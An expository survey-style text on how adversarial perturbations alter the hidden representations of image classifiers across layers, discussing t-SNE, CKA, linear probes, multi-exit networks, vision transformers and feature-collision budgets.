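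## How do the hidden representations of clean and attacked images differ with depth?

The perturbation-to-signal ratio measures how far an attack moves a picture's representation, but not what the result resembles. Two attacks can move a cat picture's representation equally far, but one may produce a typical lorry representation and the other a representation that no clean picture produces. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the representations of many clean pictures with those of their attacked versions at each layer.

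A difference between the representations of clean and attacked images is a cause of the wrong label if removing it would restore the right one. Otherwise, it is only a trace of the attack. Suppose every perturbation added a faint stripe pattern that the later layers ignore. The representations would differ clearly after the first layer, but removing the stripes would not change any label. Some early difference is inevitable, because an image and its attacked version would get identical scores if their representations were identical at any layer. An early difference is therefore weak evidence that the early layers are vulnerable, unless an experiment also tests its effect on the label.

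### Two-dimensional maps

A hidden representation can have thousands of entries, so researchers often draw it as a point on a flat map. A common method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it works. Write vᵢ for the representation of picture i at the chosen layer. The method first computes how strongly picture j counts as a neighbour of picture i, with the sum running over all pictures other than i:

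p(j|i) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖vᵢ − vₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each picture should have, and the algorithm sets each σᵢ to match it. The algorithm then computes weights for the points on the map in the same way, but with 1/(1 + squared distance) instead of the exponential, and moves the points to make the two sets of weights agree as closely as possible.

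If the data contain round, well-separated clusters, a t-SNE map keeps them apart, but clusters that are separate in the map may not be well separated in the data. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's similarity fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the map does not change. For example, suppose pictures are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 2 units apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each gives distances of 10.05 and 10.20, which differ by only 1.5%, but t-SNE still draws the same clusters.

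Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that a map cannot always show how strongly the data are clustered. They also proved that t-SNE cannot place one point very far from all the others, and found that it often draws distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. When clean and attacked pictures separate on a map, the separation is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. When they overlap, the data may still contain extreme values that the map doesn't show.

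### Centred kernel alignment

A similarity index gives one number per layer instead of a map. The usual choice is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing layers and networks. To compare clean and attacked pictures, put the clean representations in the rows of a matrix X and the attacked ones, in the same order, in the rows of Y. Then subtract each column's mean. With the simplest (linear) version of the index,

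CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from comparing two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the similarity of every pair of pictures within each set.

A value of 1 means that the two tables are proportional, so the attacked representations have the same arrangement as the clean ones, apart from a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a uniform change of scale. A value of 0 means that no entry of the clean representations correlates with any entry of the attacked ones. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that values in between have no intuitive meaning.

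CKA can equal 1 even when an attack succeeds on every image. The table gives the results of three hypothetical attacks on a ten-class network whose last hidden layer places each class at its own point, with the ten points equally far apart.

| Effect of the attack on the representations | Do the two sets overlap? | Does each picture stay close to its attacked version? | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shift by the same large vector | No | No | 1 |
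| Each class moves to the next class's point | Yes | No | 1 |
| Each class scatters evenly over the other nine points | Yes | No | 0.012 |

The second and third attacks both make the network misclassify every image, but CKA measures whether the images' grouping is preserved, not their labels. It stays at 1 in the second attack because images that were together remain together, and falls to 1/81 in the third because each class breaks up.

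A few extreme images can also dominate CKA. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that CKA can sometimes change greatly without a substantial change in the network's behaviour. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an example with two identical sets of representations, where moving a single image's representation in one set brings their CKA close to zero but leaves the classes just as separable. If the representations of 1,000 images are spread evenly over 100 directions, moving a typical one far enough reduces CKA from 1 to about 0.01.

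### Unfamiliar features or borrowed ones

Siddiqui and Breuel used t-SNE to map the activations of a ResNet-50. At every position in the picture, a convolutional layer outputs a vector with one entry per filter. Siddiqui and Breuel took 100 of these vectors from each of 1,000 images after each of four successive blocks, and coloured the points according to whether the image was clean or attacked. Each point therefore describes a patch of a picture. (On a standard 224 × 224 picture, the fourth block has only 49 positions, so 100 draws must include repeats.)

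In the normally trained network, the clean and attacked distributions already differed substantially after the first block. After the fourth block, they barely overlapped, even for vectors that probably came from the background. In the adversarially trained network, the two distributions were close after every block and shared many peaks. Siddiqui and Breuel found consistent results with two other mapping methods, UMAP and TriMap, and on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

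The separation is unlikely to be an artefact, because t-SNE does not use the colours when it places the points, and a random distortion would probably not separate attacked patches from clean ones. The separation also appears to grow between the first and fourth blocks, but this is less certain because the width of a gap on a t-SNE map is unreliable.

Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on undefended networks create feature vectors that clean pictures do not produce and that the later layers cannot classify consistently. Adversarially trained networks still misclassify many attacked pictures, even though clean and attacked pictures produce nearly the same distribution of feature vectors. They conclude that these successful attacks probably turn one familiar feature vector into another. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activations could catch attacks on an undefended network but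 would miss many on an adversarially trained one.

The second half of this inference needs a further check, because failed attacks alone could produce much of the overlap. Many attacks on an adversarially trained network fail, and an image that keeps its correct label should have a representation much like its clean one. A map of only the successful attacks would test more directly whether they imitate familiar features.

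Another kind of measurement complicates the first half. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 well past perfect training accuracy. At that stage, the last hidden representations of each class cluster tightly around one centre. Measured from the average over all images, the ten centres are about 96° apart. Su and colleagues then attacked the undefended networks with PGD and grouped the training images by the wrong labels the networks gave them. The average direction of each group was close to the clean centre of the class the network predicted.

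They also ran attacks designed to move images from each class to the next, as in the second row of the table. Every attack succeeded, and the average representations again pointed towards the new classes. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely changed the clusters. So at the last hidden layer of undefended networks, the representations of attacked images seem to resemble those of another class.

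The two findings are compatible because they concern different properties. Su and colleagues compared the directions of average representations. These averages had unequal lengths, and the individual attacked representations remained scattered. A t-SNE map depends on the distance between individual vectors, so it can separate two that point the same way but differ in length. Siddiqui and Breuel also mapped separate patches, whereas Su and colleagues used the representation that enters the final linear layer.

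In these networks, the final layer's weight vectors point along the class centres, so moving a representation towards another class's centre directly raises that class's score. The unusual lengths and scatter may contribute less to the error than this movement does, and much of them may be a by-product of the attack, even if they make an attacked image easy to recognise on a map.

### The depth at which pairs separate

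*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) pairs each attacked image with its clean original in a study of two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers, and DENSER has ten convolutional layers and an architecture found by an automated evolutionary search. The images were attacked with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, which reduced the accuracy of both networks to almost zero.

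For each layer, they drew a t-SNE map of the clean and attacked images. They counted a clean image and its attacked version as overlapping if the two were closer together on the map than the clean image was to the nearest clean image of another class. The layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap, so 1 means that every attacked image stays near its original and 0 means that none does.

The scores were close to 1 in the first layers of both networks. In WRN-28-10, the largest drops came in the last of its three groups of residual blocks. With the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel, the score was almost zero everywhere after the first block in that group. Valentim and colleagues describe the differences as emerging early, in the feature extraction layers. By "early" they mean before the final classification layer, since the largest drops in WRN-28-10 came in the last third of the network.

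The score can stay at 1 even if the disturbance grows in the early layers, because two different photographs are usually much farther apart than a photograph and its attacked copy. For example, the disturbance could grow from 2% to 40% of the distance to the nearest picture of another class without lowering the score. The near-perfect overlap in early layers is therefore compatible with the growth that Bakiskan and colleagues measured there.

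DENSER's results also show why a drop in the score at one layer need not locate the failure. Under the 8/255 attack, the score fell at an early convolution, returned almost to 1 a few layers later, and then fell to zero in the last layers. The early separation may have been an artefact of the map, or later layers may have removed most of it, so it's hard to treat that drop alone as the cause of the final error. Valentim and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each architecture, and could not reproduce the WRN-28-10 results when they retrained the network.

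In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with CKA. They compared normally and adversarially trained networks, using WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at the usual budgets. They measured CKA after every operation, including activations and batch normalisation, so they count more layers than usual.

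In the undefended networks, clean and attacked representations were highly similar in the early layers, up to as much as the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets. The similarity fell to nearly zero by the last layer. We would expect a value this low if the attacks scattered each class over many wrong ones, as in the third row of the table. In the adversarially trained networks, the similarity stayed high until about the last ten layers.

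The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 44.2% of attacked test images correctly, even though it represented clean and attacked images similarly. Cianfarani and colleagues also found little similarity between how adversarially trained and normally trained networks represent clean images. Adversarial training therefore changes how a network represents clean images, as well as bringing its representations of attacked images closer to those of clean ones. The researchers caution that their study can reveal only correlations, not causes.

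### Whether early similarity clears the early layers

These CKA results seem to conflict with Siddiqui and Breuel's maps, where the distributions differ after the first block. One reason may be that CKA subtracts the mean of each set separately. If the attacks add the same vector to every representation, CKA stays at exactly 1, while the two sets can separate completely on a map. The maps also compare patches, and clean patches of sky or wall can be so alike that a small disturbance stands out, though it may look minor when CKA compares whole images.

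CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces very high similarity between neighbouring layers in some large networks to one dominant direction that those layers share. A dominant direction could also hide the effect of an attack. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. If an attack leaves the first direction unchanged and completely scrambles the other ten, it destroys half of the total variation, but CKA only falls to 100/110, or 0.91. The network may still fail if its later layers rely on the ten scrambled directions.

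Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, questioned whether CKA could answer this question and compared what the representations can be used for. They joined the first part of one ResNet-18 to the last part of another with a layer that applies the same linear map and constant shift at every position. They trained only this layer, then measured the combined network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

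When both networks and the layer joining them were adversarially trained, the combined network kept its clean and robust accuracy, so joining two networks does not in itself destroy robustness. But when the early layers came from an undefended network and the late layers from a robust one, the combined network kept some robustness only if the join was very close to the input. With robust early layers and undefended late ones, it could remain robust if the join was close to the output.

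This experiment is better evidence of cause than a map or an index, because Balogh and Jelasity changed the network and measured the effect. It suggests that a few undefended early layers can do more harm than robust later layers can repair. It doesn't prove that the harm is irreversible, since a more flexible joining layer or retrained later layers might do better. Balogh and Jelasity also ran AutoAttack on the combined network, where it can search for perturbations that exploit the undefended early layers, whereas Cianfarani and colleagues attacked a network that was undefended throughout.

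Su and colleagues found some useful information in the early layers of undefended networks. They assigned each attacked picture to the class with the nearest clean centre, and at early layers this gave the right answer about 40% of the time. These attacks targeted the full network, however. An attacker who targeted the early layers directly might do more damage, so this figure is not the robust accuracy of a classifier built on them. (The next section covers linear probes, which read labels from representations in a similar way.)

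### Controlling the distances during training

If the arrangement of the representations causes the vulnerability, changing that arrangement during training should affect robustness. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, based a training method on this idea. They tested it with small fully connected networks, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on MNIST handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

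They trained one layer at a time and froze it before moving to the next. Each layer had its own loss:

loss = β · (classification loss) + | d_between / d_within − α |

Here d_between measures the squared distances between representations of pictures from different classes, and d_within does the same for pictures of the same class. The second term pushes the ratio of d_between to d_within towards a target α above 1, so that classes are farther apart than pictures within a class, but by a controlled amount. To compute the classification loss, which is weighted by β, Ren and colleagues attached a random linear classifier to the layer and kept its weights fixed. After training the hidden layers, they trained a final classifier on top.

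They built networks ending at the first, second or third hidden layer, and tested them with random noise and with the single-step FGSM attack. As the perturbations grew stronger, the deeper networks lost accuracy more slowly. Adding another layer trained in this way therefore helped, whereas in the undefended networks described earlier the damage tended to grow with depth. A network with the same design but trained in the usual way, all layers at once, was less robust to both the noise and the attack. The third layer was tested only together with the first two, so it might not resist attacks on its own.

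The method acts on the representations, so it could in principle provide causal evidence. But the usual training differs from it in more than the distance ratio. The usual training also updates all the layers together and uses a trainable classifier, so we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference helped. FGSM is also a weak test, because a network can resist a single gradient step through gradient masking and still fail under PGD or AutoAttack.

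Su and colleagues' results also count against a simple version of the geometric explanation. Their normally trained networks had extremely compact, well-separated classes on clean training pictures, yet PGD could reduce the networks' accuracy to zero. They also used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between outputs on clean and attacked pictures. TRADES makes networks robust, but the classes were much less compact than after ordinary adversarial training. Compact classes at the last hidden layer are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Ren and colleagues controlled the distances at every hidden layer and aimed for a moderate ratio, so their method might still work for reasons that a measurement at the last layer would not detect. One could test this by keeping the layer-by-layer training fixed, varying only the target ratio, and attacking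 each network with AutoAttack.

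## At what depth does the network begin to see the wrong class?

Maps and similarity indices show that an attack has changed a representation, but not which class the new representation resembles. Experimenters can measure this with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on single layers.

### Training and reading the probes

Alain and Bengio described the method in 2016. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, passes clean training pictures through it and records the hidden representation hₗ after each layer. For each layer, the experimenter then trains a matrix Wₗ and a vector bₗ so that

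sₗ = Wₗhₗ + bₗ

gives the correct class the highest score. Only Wₗ and bₗ change during this training, so the probes affect neither the network nor each other. Finally, the experimenter passes attacked pictures through the frozen network and reads all the probes. Each reading needs a comparison with the same probe's accuracy on clean pictures, because early probes make many mistakes even without an attack.

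Probes are linear so that they can't do much of the classification themselves. A large non-linear probe on the first layer could learn to recognise cats on its own, and its accuracy would reveal little about that layer.

Even a linear probe can be large, though. For a standard 224 × 224 picture, the first stage of a ResNet-152 produces 256 channels at 56 × 56 positions, or 802,816 numbers. A ten-class probe that weights each number separately has about 8 million weights. If the experimenter first averages each channel over all positions, the probe needs only 2,560. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, many different settings of the larger probe's weights would fit the data equally well, and training may find one that relies on details the rest of the network does not use.

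### An attack on the output, read at every layer

The best-known probe experiment on attacked pictures comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and trained the larger kind of probe on CIFAR-10, giving each probe one pass through the training data. They then attacked the full classifier on 128 pictures at the usual budget of 8/255, targeting a particular wrong class for each picture.

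The accuracy of the probes on clean pictures rose from layer to layer. Their accuracy on attacked pictures was only slightly lower at most depths, but it collapsed in the very last layers. The average probability of the target class also stayed low until the very last layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan conclude that a picture of a dog attacked to look like a car still has mostly dog-like features inside the network. The title of a related workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, states the claim more strongly.

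With 128 pictures, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows the collapse at the end clearly but gives little evidence about small losses in the earlier layers.

"The very last layers" also means something different in a network this deep. A ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks in four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, so its last stage makes up only 6% of the blocks. Valentim and colleagues found the largest separation in the last group of WRN-28-10, which makes up a third of that network's blocks. If the probes in the ResNet-152 fail during its last stage, the two results may reflect the same part of the process, even though the failure seems to come much later in the ResNet-152.

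The label can change at a late layer even when early layers contributed just as much to the error. Suppose a disturbance starts at 5% of the size it needs to cross the probes' boundaries, and grows by 20% at each of 20 layers. It reaches 92% of the necessary size after layer 16 and 111% after layer 17, so the label changes at layer 17. Stopping the growth at any four layers, including the first four, would reduce the final size from 192% to 92% and prevent the error. The probe readings are therefore compatible with the growth that Bakiskan and colleagues measured in early layers.

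The paper is unclear about which network it probes. The main text describes the ResNet-152 as fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but the caption of the most detailed chart describes probes trained on a frozen ImageNet network. If the caption is correct, the final classifier is itself a probe on features learned for a different set of images.

This could affect the comparison between depths. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on vision transformers using clean images. Probes on deeper layers did worse than probes on intermediate ones, mainly because the pretraining data differed from the probed data. In the ResNet-152, clean accuracy kept rising with depth, so any such effect was too weak to reverse the trend. But the last layers of a frozen ImageNet network might still resist attack less well on CIFAR-10 than they would if the network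 had been trained on it.

### Attacks aimed at one layer at a time

In their second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes directly. For layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, counting from the image, they used the gradient of the layer's probe with respect to the pixels to find a perturbation within the same budget that made that probe fail. They then recorded the outputs of all the other probes on the resulting 512 attacked images.

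Each attack reduced the targeted probe's accuracy to zero, but most of the damage stayed near the targeted layer. Attacks on early layers mainly affected early probes, and the same was true of middle and late layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a rough three-way split and call the effect "adversarial layer de-correlation".

It is unsurprising that an attack on a late layer can leave early probes intact. The reverse is odder, because the late layers compute everything from the output of the early ones. Let F stand for the part of the network between layers 10 and 43. The later probe's scores are then

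s₄₃ = W₄₃F(h₁₀) + b₄₃

so F and the later probe together form a non-linear reader of h₁₀. If this reader gives the correct class while the probe at layer 10 gives a wrong one, the information is still in h₁₀ and the linear probe has missed it. An attack that fools an early probe but not the later ones has exposed a weakness of the probe, not a loss of information in the layer.

Any two unrelated classifiers would show some of the separation seen between layers. Consider two linear classifiers that read the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture directly. All their weights have the same size a, but the signs of one classifier's weights are unrelated to the signs of the other's. An attacker who targets the first classifier shifts every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, which changes its score by 3,072 × 8/255 × a, or about 96a. For the second classifier, about half of these shifts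 are harmful and half are helpful, so they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by √3,072 × 8/255 × a, or about 1.7a.

The attack is thus about 55 times weaker against the classifier it did not target, and does no more harm there than random shifts of the same size. This is an extreme case, because real probes are not linear in the pixels and neighbouring probes have related gradients. But it shows why a probe can still classify correctly under an attack on another layer even if it is not robust.

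### An attack on a middle layer that reached the output

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite of this separation. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) expected that later layers could not build correct features for whole objects from wrong features for simple textures. They froze the network, trained a linear classifier on a single hidden layer, and then ran PGD on this classifier's loss instead of the network's own.

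The first experiment used a naturally trained WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, and ten PGD steps aimed at the 17th convolutional layer. It compared the activations of the 32 most active channels on clean and attacked pictures at six depths, from the 1st convolutional layer to the 31st. The activations differed more in the deeper layers, and the network misclassified the attacked pictures.

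In a second test, Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of the attack on each of seven published defences, targeting one of the last residual blocks at a time. The resulting pictures often made the network's final output wrong, even when the target was one of the earlier blocks tested.

The second test is less informative about ordinary networks, because at least some of these defences relied on gradient masking. One of them, manifold regularization, kept 77.68% accuracy under PGD but only 1.35% under AutoAttack. The complete LAFEAT attack, which combines the loss at a hidden layer with the loss at the output, reduced its accuracy to 0.21%. If a defence masks the gradients at the output, an attacker can instead use gradients from a classifier attached to a hidden layer, so the hidden layer would be useful even if it were not especially vulnerable.

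The advantage of using hidden layers in the attack nearly disappeared in a network with ordinary adversarial training. A WideResNet-32-10 trained this way kept 41.21% accuracy when LAFEAT did not use its hidden layers and 41.05% when it did. Yu and colleagues also trained a version in which the classifiers on the hidden layers learned from attacked pictures along with the output. Its accuracy was 41.50% without hidden layers in the attack and 41.26% with them. They take this as a sign that more robust hidden features make the whole network more robust, but a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 points between two single networks is too small to establish that.

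*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) attacked the hidden features of one ImageNet classifier to fool a second classifier whose weights the attacker could not see. Success depended heavily on the depth of the targeted layer. The best layers to target separated the classes well but did not follow the first network's output too closely. The attacks that transferred best also caused large disruptions in the second network's hidden features. This suggests that a perturbation aimed at a middle layer can have effects well beyond that layer, even in another network.

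### What could explain the conflict

Both groups aimed an attack at a linear classifier on a middle layer, but almost everything else about the experiments differed.

| | Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet | WideResNet-32-10 trained naturally on CIFAR-10 |
| Input to the targeted classifier | Every position of every channel | The average of each channel |
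| Reading at other layers | Accuracy of the other probes | Activity of the 32 most active channels |
| Pictures | 512 attacked pictures | Aeroplanes only |
| Effect of attacking a middle layer | Mainly the middle probes fail | Deeper activations change and the output is wrong |

The difference in readings explains some of the conflict. Channel activity can change a lot without changing a probe's label, so Yu and colleagues' comparison of activations doesn't show that probes on those layers would have failed. But they also found that the network's final label was wrong, which is the same kind of reading as a probe's label. In the ResNet-152, attacks on middle layers had little effect on the late probes.

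The loss that each group attacked may explain more. If a classifier receives only channel averages, an attack has to change those averages to change its scores, for instance by making a texture appear stronger across the whole picture. Later convolutions apply the same weights at every position, so they are likely to respond to such a change too. The larger probe has a separate weight for each position, so an attack can fool it by raising a channel in some places and lowering it in others, in a pattern that fits this probe's weights but leaves the channel's average unchanged.

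Differences between the networks could also matter. A WideResNet-32-10 has only about 15 layers left after its 17th convolutional layer, whereas most of a ResNet-152 lies beyond its 10th or even its 27th reading point. The ResNet-152 therefore has more layers that could dampen a change irrelevant to its later features. Pretraining on ImageNet may have made a further difference.

Neither group varied these factors separately. Training both kinds of probe on the same layer of one network and attacking each in turn would show how much of the conflict comes from the probe. The evidence for separation is stronger in one respect, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured accuracy at many depths, while Yu and colleagues based their result for an undefended network on activations from a single class.

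### Networks with several outputs

Some networks are built with classifiers, called exits, at several depths so that they can classify easy images early and save computation. Designers train the exits together with the rest of the network, so the exits aren't strictly probes, but they allow the same experiment with better results.

*NEO-KD* (2023) reports such an experiment on CIFAR-100, using an adversarially trained baseline network with seven exits. The researchers selected test images that all seven exits classified correctly, attacked one exit at a time with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, and measured how often each exit failed. The table gives these rates, rounded to the nearest per cent, for attacks on the first, middle and last exits.

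| Exit that gives the label | Attack on the first exit | Attack on the middle exit | Attack on the last exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 27% | 16% |
| Second | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| Third | 21% | 32% | 16% |
| Fourth (middle) | 18% | 73% | 18% |
| Fifth | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| Sixth | 13% | 25% | 36% |
| Seventh (last) | 13% | 23% | 80% |

Across all seven targets, the attacks succeeded 73% to 82% of the time at the targeted exit and 23.68% of the time on average at the others. Of those other exits, the ones next to the target were fooled most often. This result falls between near-complete separation and a disruption that carries through to the output. An attack on the first exit fooled the last one only 13% of the time, so there is no sign that errors accumulate with depth.

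The separation also depends on how the exits are trained. Training the earlier exits to imitate the last exit's predictions raised the average failure rate at untargeted exits to 33.36%. The method in *NEO-KD*, which encourages the exits to differ in how they rank the wrong classes, lowered it to 20.12%. Only the training changed, not the arrangement of layers, so depth alone does not determine how far an attack spreads.

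An attacker can also target all the exits at once. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an average attack, which looks for one perturbation that raises the mean loss over all exits. *NEO-KD* found that this attack cut the baseline network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to between 16.82% and 19.41% at each of the seven exits. (These figures include pictures that the exits misclassify without an attack, so they are not directly comparable with the table.) One perturbation can therefore harm every exit, and attacks on a single exit leave the others mostly intact because their objective does not reward damage elsewhere.

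The same problem affected a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built by combining the probes' predictions. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 4%, as a later section explains.

### Readings from vision transformers

The evidence on transformers is more scattered, and much of it does not come from class probes. An exploratory experiment in 2024 probed for simple concepts in the vision part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The experimenters labelled 2,579 training pictures and 336 test pictures of fruit and vegetables, in 36 classes, by colour, shape and background. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer. They also attached a classifier to the frozen CLIP model and attacked it with repeated gradient steps.

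In one case, a picture of a lemon was altered until the classifier returned "tomato". At layer 11, the last layer, the probe for "ovaloid" gradually stopped responding and the probe for "sphere" began to respond. The "sphere" reading did not change at layers 0 and 6. When a picture of a lemon was altered until it was classified as a banana, the reading for "yellow", a colour both fruits share, stayed the same at layers 0, 6 and 11. When a picture of a tomato was altered until it was classified as a lemon, the "sphere" reading disappeared at layer 11.

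These readings resemble those from the ResNet-152, but the experimenters described them as preliminary and qualitative. They weren't confident that the probes measured the intended concepts, and warned that the late appearance of "sphere" might be an artefact of the labels. Even on clean pictures, the "sphere" probe worked better in later layers, and a probe that barely detects spheres at layer 0 can't show whether an attack has added one there. The colour probes worked at every layer, so tracking "yellow" and "red" as a lemon turns into a tomato would be a better test of the early layers.

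Attacks also don't always activate recognisable features of the target class. *Line of Sight* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study a model that answers questions about pictures. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden representation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The study used PGD to change the model's answer from one class to another. The attack usually changed hundreds of features, and the ones that changed most appeared random rather than related to the new answer. Attacks that replace one fruit's shape with another's may therefore not be typical.

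Counting individual neurons gives a different view of where the changes occur. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared a vision transformer's top-ranked neurons for clean and attacked images at each layer. Few of these neurons were specific to the attacked images in layers 0 to 2. In layers 3 to 8, the share that were specific reached 30% to 40% when the researchers counted at least the top 1% of neurons, and it dropped markedly in the last one or two layers.

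The neuron count therefore points to the middle layers, whereas the concept probes changed at the end of the network. Both results can be right, because different neurons can become the most active in a layer without changing a probe's output, and changes in a few important neurons can be enough to alter it. The networks and attacks also differed.

Researchers often study transformers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final classifier to the hidden representation at every layer and needs no extra training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier that collects information about the whole picture in one vector. They fine-tuned the network on 10,000 blurred or noisy pictures, then used the logit lens on this vector at each layer.

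Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. The correct class also took the lead at an earlier layer on average, though this average includes only pictures for which it led at some layer, and an early lead can be lost later. In the middle-to-late layers, the probability of the correct class rose above its probability in the other models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from these layers, but say that this needs further investigation. No attacker chose the blur or noise, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title. Training on blur did not help with noise, and training on noise did not help with blur, so there is little reason to expect the result to carry over to PGD.

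The depth at which a class becomes readable also varies between objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The positions covering a plate gave uninformative words in the early layers and "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards. For a hat and a bowl, the correct word ranked first in the earliest layers. An average over many pictures can hide such differences. If the wrong class appears at layer 10 for half of the attacked pictures and at layer 40 for the rest, the average curve has a step at both layers, although each picture changes at only one of them.

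### Whether a correct reading means that the layer is robust

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's second experiment is strong evidence that the early and middle layers are vulnerable too, not only the last ones. When they aimed the attack at a probe on an early or middle layer, that probe's accuracy fell to zero at the same budget. Probes on these layers had stayed accurate on attacked pictures in the first experiment, but that attack was aimed at something else.

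Training against attacks on the output does not remove this problem either. Hu and colleagues trained a small network with three exits on MNIST, against attacks on the final exit only. Each picture left the network at the first exit with high enough confidence. The network kept 98.14% accuracy against new attacks on the second exit, which is next to the final one, but only 60.50% against attacks on the more distant first exit.

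A correct probe may also depend on directions that the later layers hardly use. Suppose clean pictures of class A produce the hidden values (1, 1) and clean pictures of class B produce (−1, −1). A probe that adds the two values separates the classes perfectly. So does a later layer that gives the second value ten times as much weight as the first. An attack changes (1, 1) to (1, −0.5). The probe's score falls from 2 to 0.5 and still indicates class A, but the later layer's score falls from 11 to −4 and indicates class B.

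The information the probe found is present in this example, but the network uses it too little to prevent the error. One could attribute the error to the earlier layers, where the second value changes, or to the later layer, which relies so heavily on that value. We can't tell which from the probe's reading.

The logit lens avoids part of this problem because it reads only the directions that the final classifier uses. But it may miss information that an early layer stores in a different form, which later layers convert. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the method shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses, and that later layers may overwrite the leading prediction. To find out which directions matter, an experimenter has to change them and observe the output, as in activation patching, which a later section covers.

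A fairer test of a layer would keep the network frozen, train a probe on attacks aimed at that probe, and then measure the probe's accuracy under new attacks. High accuracy would show that the layer preserves enough information to classify attacked pictures, regardless of how later layers use it. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a different probe might still succeed unless there is a feature collision, where pictures from different classes produce the same features at that layer.

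## Which layers discard information that no later layer can recover?

When a linear probe predicts the wrong class from a layer's activations, a better probe might still predict the right one. But no probe can classify both pictures correctly in a feature collision, where two attacked pictures of different classes produce the same activations at a layer. Every later layer then receives the same input for both.

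### The smallest budget that produces a collision

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, ask how large the budget must be before two given pictures collide. Write f for the part of the network from the image up to and including the layer, and u and v for two pictures of different classes. Their colliding budget is

ε*(u, v) = the smallest ε for which f(u + δ) = f(v + δ′), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ′‖ ≤ ε

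Both pictures, u and v, may change. Even without a network, they become the same picture once each has moved halfway towards the other, so the colliding budget never exceeds half the distance between them. No layer can raise the budget, because two pictures that collide at one layer also collide at every later layer. Any drop in the budget from one layer to the next is therefore the later layer's own contribution.

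For example, suppose a layer maps (x₁, x₂) to x₁ + 10x₂, as the two-layer network in the first section does overall. The picture (1, 0.1) belongs to class A and gives 2, while (−1, −0.1) belongs to class B and gives −2. If each coordinate can change by up to ε, each output can move by up to 11ε. The outputs meet when 2 − 11ε = −2 + 11ε, which gives ε = 2/11, or about 0.18. At that point the pictures are roughly (0.82, −0.08) and (−0.82, 0.08), and the layer maps both to zero.

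A layer that kept the two coordinates separate would be much harder to exploit. The attacker would have to make the pictures identical, which takes a budget of 1 because their first coordinates differ by 2.

For a linear layer and a Euclidean budget, Bhagoji and colleagues derive an exact formula. The attacker's best strategy is to give both pictures the same output as their midpoint, (u + v)/2. A change in a direction that the layer ignores would be wasted, so the colliding budget is half the length of the part of v − u that the layer does not ignore:

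ε*(u, v) = ½ ‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖

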